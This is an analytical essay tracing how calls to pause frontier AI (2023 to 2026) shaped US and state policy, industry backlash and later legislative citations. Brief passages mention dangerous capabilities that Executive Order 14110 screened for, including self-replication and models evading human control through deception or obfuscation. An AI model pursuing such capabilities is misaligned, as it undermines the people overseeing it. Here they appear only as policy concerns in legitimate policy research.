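On 4 May 2023, five weeks after the letter became public, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google and Microsoft while the administration worked on guidance for AI, Fortune reported. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also attended. This is probably one of the meetings the Future of Life Institute had in mind.

Seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe what they promised:

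- to have "red teams" inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
- to protect the weights of unreleased models
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their safety
- to study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
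- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The July version of the commitments applied to models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", and GPT-4 came first in its list of examples. This wording is close to the 2023 letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", but the similarity is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who wanted to exempt existing products in mid-2023 would have had to mention GPT-4. The commitments set out what companies should do with models above that threshold, which the letter had asked them to stop training. In September the White House replaced the industry-wide threshold with one for each company, so that the commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

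### Whether the companies kept their promises

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept the commitments. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that they met each one. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

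The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure is impossible because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

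A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight was about publishing information, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are also unreliable. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies received the points even though they didn't make such models. The two scorers for each item disagreed on about a quarter of the items, mostly because the commitments were vague.

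The bigger problem is that nobody scored the companies before July 2023. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise. OpenAI let outsiders test GPT-4 before its release, months before it promised to allow such testing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' existing practices. The commitments may have changed company behaviour, but the companies would probably have earned a good part of that 53% without them.

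### What the order made companies report

Steven Levy of Wired put the order's length at 20,000 words. Much of it concerns fraud, civil rights, workers and the government's own use of AI. The rules for frontier models are in one part of section 4.

Biden based those rules on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control.

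Each company had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how it protected the training and the weights from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for the tests. Until then, companies had to hand over results on certain dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication, only if they had tested for them.

Nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, so the order also set provisional thresholds, which the Commerce Department could change.

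| What the order measured | Threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train a model | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | About five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 |
| Computation to train a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | Over 10<sup>23</sup> operations | A thousandth of the general threshold |
| Peak speed of a computing cluster in one data centre | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | About 13 times the 25,000 chips that trained GPT-4 |

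A cluster that just met the third threshold, running at one-third of its peak speed, would reach the first threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 35 days. Anyone who owned such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they had no plans to train a model.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose separate rules for cloud providers. An American provider would have to report any foreign customer who used its computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and would have to make its foreign resellers do the same. Those resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities. In a notice to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, Biden justified the rules by citing a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Obama had declared that emergency in 2015 and Trump had extended it to cloud services in January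 2021, so this part of the order continued a policy older than any of the calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI.

### Reporting is not pausing

Suppose a company planned a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. The 2023 letter's terms would have ruled out the run, whereas under the order the company would have had to report the run and its security measures to the Commerce Department but could have gone ahead. If its red team then found that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company would have had to report that result and what it had done about it. The reporting rules gave the department no power to stop the training or block the release.

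A compute threshold can trigger a pause instead of a report. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such a threshold and mentions 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a possible first ceiling. A government would need to know who was training what before it could enforce a pause, so the order would have been a useful step towards one. The letter had also called for such tracking, alongside its main demand.

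The order's threshold was also so high that it covered few models at first. None of the models released while the order was in force has an Epoch AI estimate above 10<sup>26</sup>, although several have no estimate. The first model on Epoch's list to exceed the threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Since the reporting duty covered training as well as release, xAI would probably have had to report Grok-3 while it was in development.

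### Where the threshold came from

The Future of Life Institute's staff had also suggested a compute threshold, but the documentary evidence points mostly to RAND as the source of the one in the order.

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had worked in Biden's White House. On 8 March 2023, 20 days before the letter became public, he advised senators to consider tracking where AI hardware goes and what people use it for, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023). On 19 April, at the hearing where Senator Rounds asked about the letter, he proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023).

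In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by 24 researchers from think tanks, universities and AI companies, made the case for a reporting duty in more detail. It argued that regulators needed "visibility" into frontier development and gave 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example of a threshold. On 19 September, six weeks before the order, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), a RAND scientist's testimony to the Senate, used the same number.

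| Date in 2023 | Source | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Matheny | Track AI hardware and its use |
| 28 March | The 2023 letter | Track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power |
| 31 March | Future of Life Institute staff | Pause training above some amount of computation; no figure |
| 19 April | Matheny | Report clusters over 1,000 chips, runs over 10<sup>27</sup> bit operations and models over 100 billion parameters |
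| July | Anderljung and colleagues | Register and report frontier models; 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example |
| 19 September | Alstott | Report clusters over 10,000 chips; secure and test models over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | Report models over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and clusters over 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second |

Matheny's April figure was ten times the final one, but in a different unit. US chip export rules count a calculation on 16-bit numbers as 16 bit operations. If he was counting the same way, his threshold was about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> ordinary operations, a little below the order's.

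The order's wording also points to Anderljung and colleagues. They listed evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" as an example of a dangerous capability. The order's definition of a dual-use model uses the same phrase, with "or" in place of "and". The phrase is unusual enough to be close to conclusive evidence that the drafters took it from the paper, though they could have got it from one of the many people who worked on the paper, or from an earlier text that both groups had read.

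RAND's part in the drafting is also documented, mostly by Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. RAND's spokesperson acknowledged only initial recommendations for some provisions. To argue that the order served large AI companies, Cruz noted that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, had given RAND $16 million. He also claimed that the order adopted all six of Alstott's proposals. That overstates the overlap, because the reporting rules contain nothing like Alstott's suggestion that models judged insufficiently safe could be held back until their developers fixed them.

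Matheny and Buchanan also had ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* notes that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views. The ties suggest a common cause, though, since people in this circle had worried about advanced AI for years before the letter gave the public a reason to.

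The letter could still have pushed RAND from a vague idea about tracking hardware in early March to a list of numbers in April. But the April hearing was about the Defense Department, which is enough to explain why a defence law came up, and the testimony doesn't mention a pause. The prior probability that the letter was necessary for the reporting duty is taken here as 10%. The chance of finding such an early proposal, from the organisation that later supplied drafts, is perhaps 15% if the letter was necessary and 50% if it wasn't. The March testimony therefore lowers the probability to about 3%.

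### What officials say moved the President

In the best-known story about the order, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about", so by his account the film added to existing fears. Fortune (2023) notes that the film premiered on 12 July, when the order was already months in the making, and that nobody has said exactly when Biden saw it. The companies signed their commitments just nine days after the premiere, so the film can hardly have prompted those either.

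Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of sound (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*). Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each spent two meetings on AI. He believed the government had acted too late on social media, and Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, recalled him saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House about AI's existing harms, which helps explain why the order covers so much besides frontier models.

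Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, puts the turning point in March 2023, when she showed him ChatGPT in the Oval Office. She told Levy, in an interview reprinted by the newsletter Ben's Bites, that her team had the chatbot explain an old lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey as if to a first-grader, draft a legal brief about it and turn it into a song in the style of Bruce Springsteen, who had just received a medal from Biden. She said Biden's "sense of urgency" changed in that period. She told TIME that he immediately asked how people would use the technology and what other countries were doing. TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) suggests that the order might not have happened without her.

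The medal ceremony took place on 21 March, so the demonstration fell within about a week of the letter's publication, but the dates don't show which came first. Prabhakar's account also gives her a leading part, and Buchanan's, which begins with scaling laws, reflects well on people who noticed them early. Asked when the wider world began paying attention to AI, Buchanan mentioned a 2023 New York Times article by Kevin Roose but did not mention an open letter.

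Barack Obama may also have helped. According to TheBlaze, aides to Obama and Biden told NBC News that the two men discussed AI by phone in June and that Obama then advised the White House on the order. The call came within weeks of the extinction warning, but the aides didn't connect the two events.

None of these officials names the 2023 letter or the extinction warning. Buchanan seems to have rejected the scenario many people associate with the warning. In *All Things AI*, a Geopolitics Decanted podcast recorded at the White House, he discussed why the deadly threat comes from malicious people using AI rather than from "Terminator"-style killer machines. The order also covers models that evade human control, which shows that his colleagues hadn't dismissed the danger from AI itself.

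The lack of any mention in these accounts is only modest evidence that neither text was necessary for the order, because a White House that wanted America to lead in AI had little reason to credit people who wanted to stop it. If either text had been necessary, there might still be a 50% chance that none of the accounts would mention it, compared with 90% if neither was. That would lower a 10% prior that either was necessary to about 6%. The weaker claim that the publicity made it easier for staff to get the President's time seems much more likely, but showing it would take diaries or internal emails.

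### What survived January 2025

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had been in effect for less than 15 months, and its reporting duty, which was due to start within 90 days, for about a year. In a 2024 paper that Cruz quotes, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

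Trump's revocation of the order didn't cancel the voluntary commitments, which the companies had said they would keep until regulations covered the same issues. Government testing also continued. In May 2026 the leading models were still going through voluntary tests at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the threshold is now in a statute that a president can't simply revoke.

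Trump's own orders later addressed some of the same issues. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Congressional Research Service found that the order he signed in June 2026 gave agencies several tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but the new order made government oversight of frontier models voluntary and required no licence.

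## The backlash against the calls, 2023 to 2026

Calls for a pause may also have provoked people to organise against any regulation of AI. Reid Hoffman worried about this in 2023, when he said the letter hurt its own cause. His claim needs the same standard of proof as the organisers' claims of success. If opponents were reacting to the calls, they would likely have named them, or at least the idea of slowing AI down, and been less hostile to rules unrelated to a slowdown. Opponents who fought those rules just as hard were probably defending interests that any regulation would have affected.

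### The critics of 2023

The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days after the letter became public, four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" made software seem sentient and drew attention away from companies that were exploiting people and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, according to the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

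Other researchers who study AI's present harms made similar objections. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepted that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were all risks, but not in the way the letter implied. The Future of Life Institute pointed to its FAQs, which acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and other existing harms. The FAQs answered the criticism that the institute was indifferent to these harms, but not the objection that its letter was a distraction.

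These critics wanted more regulation, and sooner, so they don't fit the claim that the letter turned people against regulation. They may have weakened the organisers by dividing people who could have lobbied together. But the split was older than the letter, and Gebru had already lost her job at Google partly because of the same paper.

Critics also disagreed about how fear affects governments. A *Nature* editorial, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, argued that visions of all-powerful AI encourage countries to race each other and also weaken the case for regulating companies. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* argues instead that extreme rhetoric can push policymakers into adopting strict rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation". Neither prediction fits 2023 especially well. Britain talked about catastrophe but passed no binding rules, while the EU kept strengthening a law it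 had started drafting before the alarm began.

Another group opposed any slowdown. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research lab Google Brain, called a government moratorium "anti-competitive" and "awful innovation policy", and said AI was already helping people in education and health care, Fortune reported. The investor Bill Ackman said a pause would give "bad guys" time to catch up. In July, BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published a letter against doomsday predictions and said it had earlier called the pause unrealistic and useful to bad actors, according to Fortune (2023). All of them were plainly responding to the call for a pause, but they were only stating opinions. No government was considering a pause, so none of them needed to organise a campaign against one.

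Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, writing that slowing AI would cost lives and likening the preventable deaths to murder. His firm invests in AI companies, so it had reasons to oppose restrictions even without the letter. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, also opposed a slowdown. The movement began in 2022, so the letter can't have created it, but it did give the movement something to argue against.

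### Who paid the safety advocates

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding a programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the network was pushing Washington to focus on distant catastrophes and towards licensing rules that might favour the leading companies. Senator Ted Cruz drew on Politico's later reporting about RAND's part in Biden's executive order for his letter to RAND's president.

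Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk for years before the 2023 letter. The publicity that spring may have made its grants more newsworthy, but the reporting was about money and access, not a pause. The reporting's more lasting effect was to give opponents a story about a well-funded network behind the warnings, which they could use against any safety rule, including ones that would not slow anyone down.

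### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first big legislative fight. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. From 2026 they would also have had to hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them for violations. A company that met these requirements could have trained a model of any size.

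The bill was more closely connected to the extinction warning than to the pause letter, because the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also linked the bill to extinction fears, blaming such regulation on a handful of think tanks promoting an illusion of existential risk. But most opponents gave other reasons. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should make such rules, and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Andreessen Horowitz and many founders objected that it could make developers liable for what other people did with openly released models. Opponents would have raised these objections to liability and state regulation even if the bill's backers had never mentioned extinction.

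Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that by covering only the largest models it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the preceding weeks, on subjects such as deepfakes. Exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which also concerns catastrophic risk but places a far lighter burden on companies, mainly requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This suggests that he had objected to the burden SB 1047 would have imposed, rather than that the warnings had discredited rules about catastrophe.

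Without the calls and warnings, SB 1047 might have faced slightly less ridicule. It might also never have existed, because one of its sponsors got much of its public standing from the extinction warning. The bill would probably have had no more than a one in twenty chance of becoming law without the calls and warnings.

### The Paris speech and the state-law moratorium

At the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He added, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He was referring to the Bletchley summit, not to an open letter. If the calls provoked him, they probably did so through Bletchley. The chance that the extinction warning was necessary for that summit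 is only about 6% to 18%, so the chance that it was necessary for Vance's speech by this route can't be higher.

Vance's suspicion of large companies that ask for safety rules is more directly connected to the calls. He also said in Paris that when a large incumbent asks for such rules, governments should ask whether they would benefit the public or the incumbent. As a senator in July 2024, he had voiced the same suspicion of technology executives who warned Congress of terrible dangers. The extinction warning, which company heads had signed, was the sort of statement he distrusted. But Altman had asked the Senate for licensing two weeks before that warning, so Vance could have formed his view from the hearings alone. Much of the rest of his Paris speech was about European rules on privacy and online content, which none of the calls had asked for.

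Three months later the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported a moratorium, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The moratorium would have blocked many state laws on discrimination in hiring and AI-generated impersonation, along with any on frontier models. Supporters complained of a "patchwork" of state rules and warned that China would take the lead. Since a hiring-bias law has nothing to do with pausing models like GPT-5, the moratorium's breadth is strong evidence that its supporters were defending interests any regulation would have affected.

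On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, moved the amendment after abandoning a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years. She wanted to protect children online and her state's musicians, whose voices AI could copy. Republican governors objected on behalf of their states. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Cruz had led the effort to pass it but voted to remove it once he had lost, so the tally greatly understates its support. The calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI seem to have had little influence on either the attempt to bar state laws or its defeat.

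### Leading the Future

In August 2025, less than two months after the vote, some of the same companies' leaders and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but can't give them money or coordinate with them, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains. The network's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

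Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, came closer than anyone else in the moratorium fight to citing the calls as a reason. They said there was a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and that their network would be the "counterforce". In the same sentence they accused this force of wanting a patchwork of regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's goal as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

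Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Leading the Future hoped to match the success of Fairshake, a super PAC that had Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors and Vlasto as a spokesman. Fairshake came from the cryptocurrency industry, which nobody had asked to pause. With a 10% prior that the calls were necessary for the new fund, the leaders' statement perhaps doubles the odds, because they would be more likely to complain of a slowdown if the calls had prompted them. Fairshake then halves them, because the chance of finding that the same people had already built such a fund against ordinary financial regulation is perhaps 30% if the calls were necessary and 60% if they weren't. That returns the estimate to about 10%. The Statement on Superintelligence can't have contributed, since it came out two months after the fund's launch.

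By the November 2026 elections there were two rival AI networks. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Any total for "AI money" therefore includes money spent in favour of regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives figures for the whole campaign, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the official filings shortly before the vote.

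| Spending | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |
| Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Both networks, on Alex Bores in one New York primary | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| Leading the Future, general election | About $10 million | Stan |
| Of that network's spending, South Carolina Senate race | $4.8 million | Stan |
| Leading the Future, money left afterwards | Just over $20 million | Stan |

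Some reports give a figure of $250 million, but cryptocurrency funds spent about $170 million of that. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, concludes that in races where the money could have made a difference, most of it backed losing candidates.

Alex Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. The act is much weaker than a pause, but Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, which brings Stan's total to about $23 million, slightly above Sledge's. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result therefore does not show that voters rejected regulation or that the money worked, although it may have warned other lawmakers that writing an AI law can attract well-funded opposition.

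The fund then avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Its largest spending in such a race supported Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and systems whose makers said they would take jobs "and maybe kill us all". Talk of extinction may have added to the hostility, but electricity bills and jobs affect most voters more directly.

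### Can a radical demand help moderate ones?

The opposite hypothesis is that calls for a pause made milder rules easier to pass. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. When one part of a movement makes extreme demands, officials and the public may come to see the rest as reasonable. Hoffman feared a negative effect, in which the extreme part discredits the whole movement.

*Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (Haines, 1984) found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations grew as other activists became more militant, probably because white donors wanted to strengthen the moderates. The timing fits a radical flank effect, but the moderates' famous victories in those years may also have attracted donors.

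Experiments can vary the radical group while keeping the moderate group the same. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) described fictional animal-rights and climate groups to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. The calls for a pause had a radical agenda but used one of the mildest tactics, collecting signatures. If the result carries over to AI, it gives little reason to think that the calls increased public support for moderates.

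*Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, by Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, describes a closer parallel. McKibben's organisation, 350.org, asked universities to sell their investments in fossil fuels, a radical demand that activists pursued mostly by peaceful means. The demand gained limited support, but previously marginal ideas in American debate, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. But the researchers measured what people wrote about, and the United States still has no federal carbon tax.

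Several episodes in AI policy are consistent with the idea that calls for a pause made moderate rules more acceptable, but they don't prove it. The MEPs who answered the 2023 letter distanced themselves from its "alarmist" parts and promised rules for foundation models. Senators dismissed a pause and discussed licensing in the same hearing. Holden Karnofsky presented conditional pauses as a compromise. But the MEPs had already proposed much of their text, and Altman had his own reasons to suggest licensing. Better evidence would be a case in which an official opposed a moderate rule, then accepted it to avoid a pause.

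SB 53 is the closest case, since Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill on a similar subject, though SB 1047 was not a call for a pause. The sequence suggests that a failed bill can make a weaker one easier to pass by familiarizing lawmakers and lobbyists with the details, which a letter can't do.

### Sacks's dare and Gomez's objection

By September 2026, some of the people asking for a slowdown ran the leading AI companies, and they became targets of the backlash. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI development needed to be paced. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed his general direction within nine hours. Late that night, David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March and still held a senior role on the president's science council, dared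 OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. He wrote that if they refused, their appeal would prove to have been a "bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop".

Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that rival labs could discuss safety and coordinate a slowdown. Sacks replied that they wanted it to "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks also rejected an approval process for models, arguing that companies already had to make safe products or face lawsuits.

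His test can't show that a company is trying to capture the rules. A company with that aim would probably keep going, but so would many that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down and feared losing ground to rivals. If the first kind would continue 95% of the time and the second 80%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would move someone from even odds to only a 54% probability of capture. Slowing down alone would be stronger evidence, because the same figures give a ratio of 4 in favour of sincerity. Amodei had written that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

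Sacks had other explanations for the alarm. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic." According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he also suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose warning had set off that month's debate, was "orchestrated". In this case the backlash was clearly about a slowdown, because Sacks named that demand and the people who made it.

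But Sacks did not reject all regulation. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on his Bloomberg interview two days after the post, says that he opposed an industry-wide slowdown but would accept narrow rules on transparency and auditing if the auditors were truly independent of the companies. This looks like a positive radical flank effect, in which an opponent of a large demand concedes a smaller one. The evidence is weak, though, because Trump had already ordered officials to consider a national disclosure standard in December 2025, while Sacks was his adviser. Berkowitz saw a similar calculation among the companies, which might be endorsing safety measures to avoid a crackdown designed by others, such as the pause Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to impose.

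Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the most detailed objection. "AI needs guardrails. That is not the dispute and never has been," he wrote in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He opposed letting a few dominant Silicon Valley firms write the standards for everyone and decide how fast the technology should advance.

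Gomez compared Amodei's plan for outside evaluators to the American credit-rating system. In 1975 the US financial regulator approved three firms to rate bonds for its capital rules, but it never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms for their ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. By analogy, if a government accepted safety reports only from evaluators chosen by the leading labs, the evaluators might be lenient with their clients, and smaller developers might struggle to get approval.

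Cohere competes with the leading labs, so it would gain from rules that kept them from setting the terms. But the danger Gomez described is real, and publishing the criteria for evaluators would reduce it without abandoning evaluation. The 2023 letter called for auditors independent of the labs and new regulators. On those points Gomez was closer to the letter's signatories than to the accelerationists, even though he was attacking a plan to slow down.

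## Citations in official documents, 2023 to 2026

Organisers and opponents both have reasons to exaggerate what the calls achieved. Official documents provide a partial check on their claims, because anyone can look up who referred to a call, when, and for what purpose. Citations are the easiest sign of influence to count, but they can be misread because people quote texts that merely agree with them as well as texts that changed their minds.

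### Four grades

Grading each citation by how the speaker or author treats the call distinguishes endorsements from dismissals, which a plain count would lump together.

| Grade | What the speaker or author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | Refers to the call without building an argument on it | Senator Hawley asking witnesses about the 2023 letter |
| Use as evidence | Relies on the call or its signatories to show that a danger is real or urgent | Von der Leyen quoting the extinction warning |
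| Adoption of the demand | Cites the call and asks for what it asks for | Baroness Foster in January 2026, described below |
| Explicit rejection | Refers to the call and argues against its demand | Senator Blumenthal answering that "the world won't wait" |

Each person or committee gets one grade per document for how they cite each call. The highest possible grade for citing the extinction warning is "use as evidence", because the warning makes no specific demand that anyone could adopt. Someone who opposes a moratorium without referring to any call gets no grade.

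### A search that others can repeat

The simplest way to find citations is to search official databases for the calls' exact titles, starting from 28 March 2023. The main sources are Congress.gov, for the Congressional Record and bills; Hansard and select committee reports, for Britain; the European Parliament's written questions and research studies; US state legislatures' bill analyses; and the UN Digital Library.

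Titles alone miss a lot, because politicians rarely give them. A second search should use distinctive phrases from each text.

| Text | Title to search for | Phrases to search for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | "profound risks to society and humanity"; "more powerful than GPT-4" |
| Extinction warning | "Statement on AI Risk" | "the risk of extinction from AI" |
| October 2025 statement | "Statement on Superintelligence" | "strong public buy-in" |
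| July 2026 employees' statement | "Pacing the Frontier" | "beyond our ability to understand or control" |

Two Californian documents print the first word of the extinction warning as "[m]itigating", so a search for the whole sentence could miss them. Starting the search phrase at "the risk" avoids this problem. A researcher should also record how many documents mention AI at all, because if citations of a call double while debates about AI triple, the call is cited less often relative to the number of debates.

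### Ten citations

The citations below are known examples, not a complete count. They come from London, Sacramento and Washington, and do not include any from the 2023 Senate hearings or the EU.

| Date | Speaker or author | Text cited | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | Lord Fairfax, House of Lords | Extinction warning | Use as evidence |
| 2 April 2024 | California Senate Judiciary Committee, on SB 1047 | 2023 letter and extinction warning | Use as evidence |
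| 16 July 2025 | California Assembly privacy committee, on SB 53 | Extinction warning | Use as evidence |
| 11 September 2025 | The same committee, on a later version of SB 53 | Extinction warning | Use as evidence |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Fairfax, House of Lords | Extinction warning | Use as evidence |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Goldsmith, House of Lords | 2023 letter and extinction warning | Use as evidence |
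| 8 January 2026 | Baroness Ritchie, House of Lords | Extinction warning | Use as evidence |
| 29 January 2026 | Baroness Foster, House of Lords | Statement on Superintelligence | Adoption of the demand |
| 29 January 2026 | Lord Clement-Jones, House of Lords | Statement on Superintelligence, under another name | Adoption of the demand |
| 10 August 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders, letter to company heads | Pacing the Frontier, unnamed | Use as evidence |

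Only the three Californian documents give a title, all in footnotes, so a title search would have missed every politician in the table.

The extinction warning appears seven times, the 2023 letter twice and the Statement on Superintelligence twice. The seven citations are not all independent, since Lord Fairfax made two of them and the Assembly committee's staff used the same sentence in both of their analyses.

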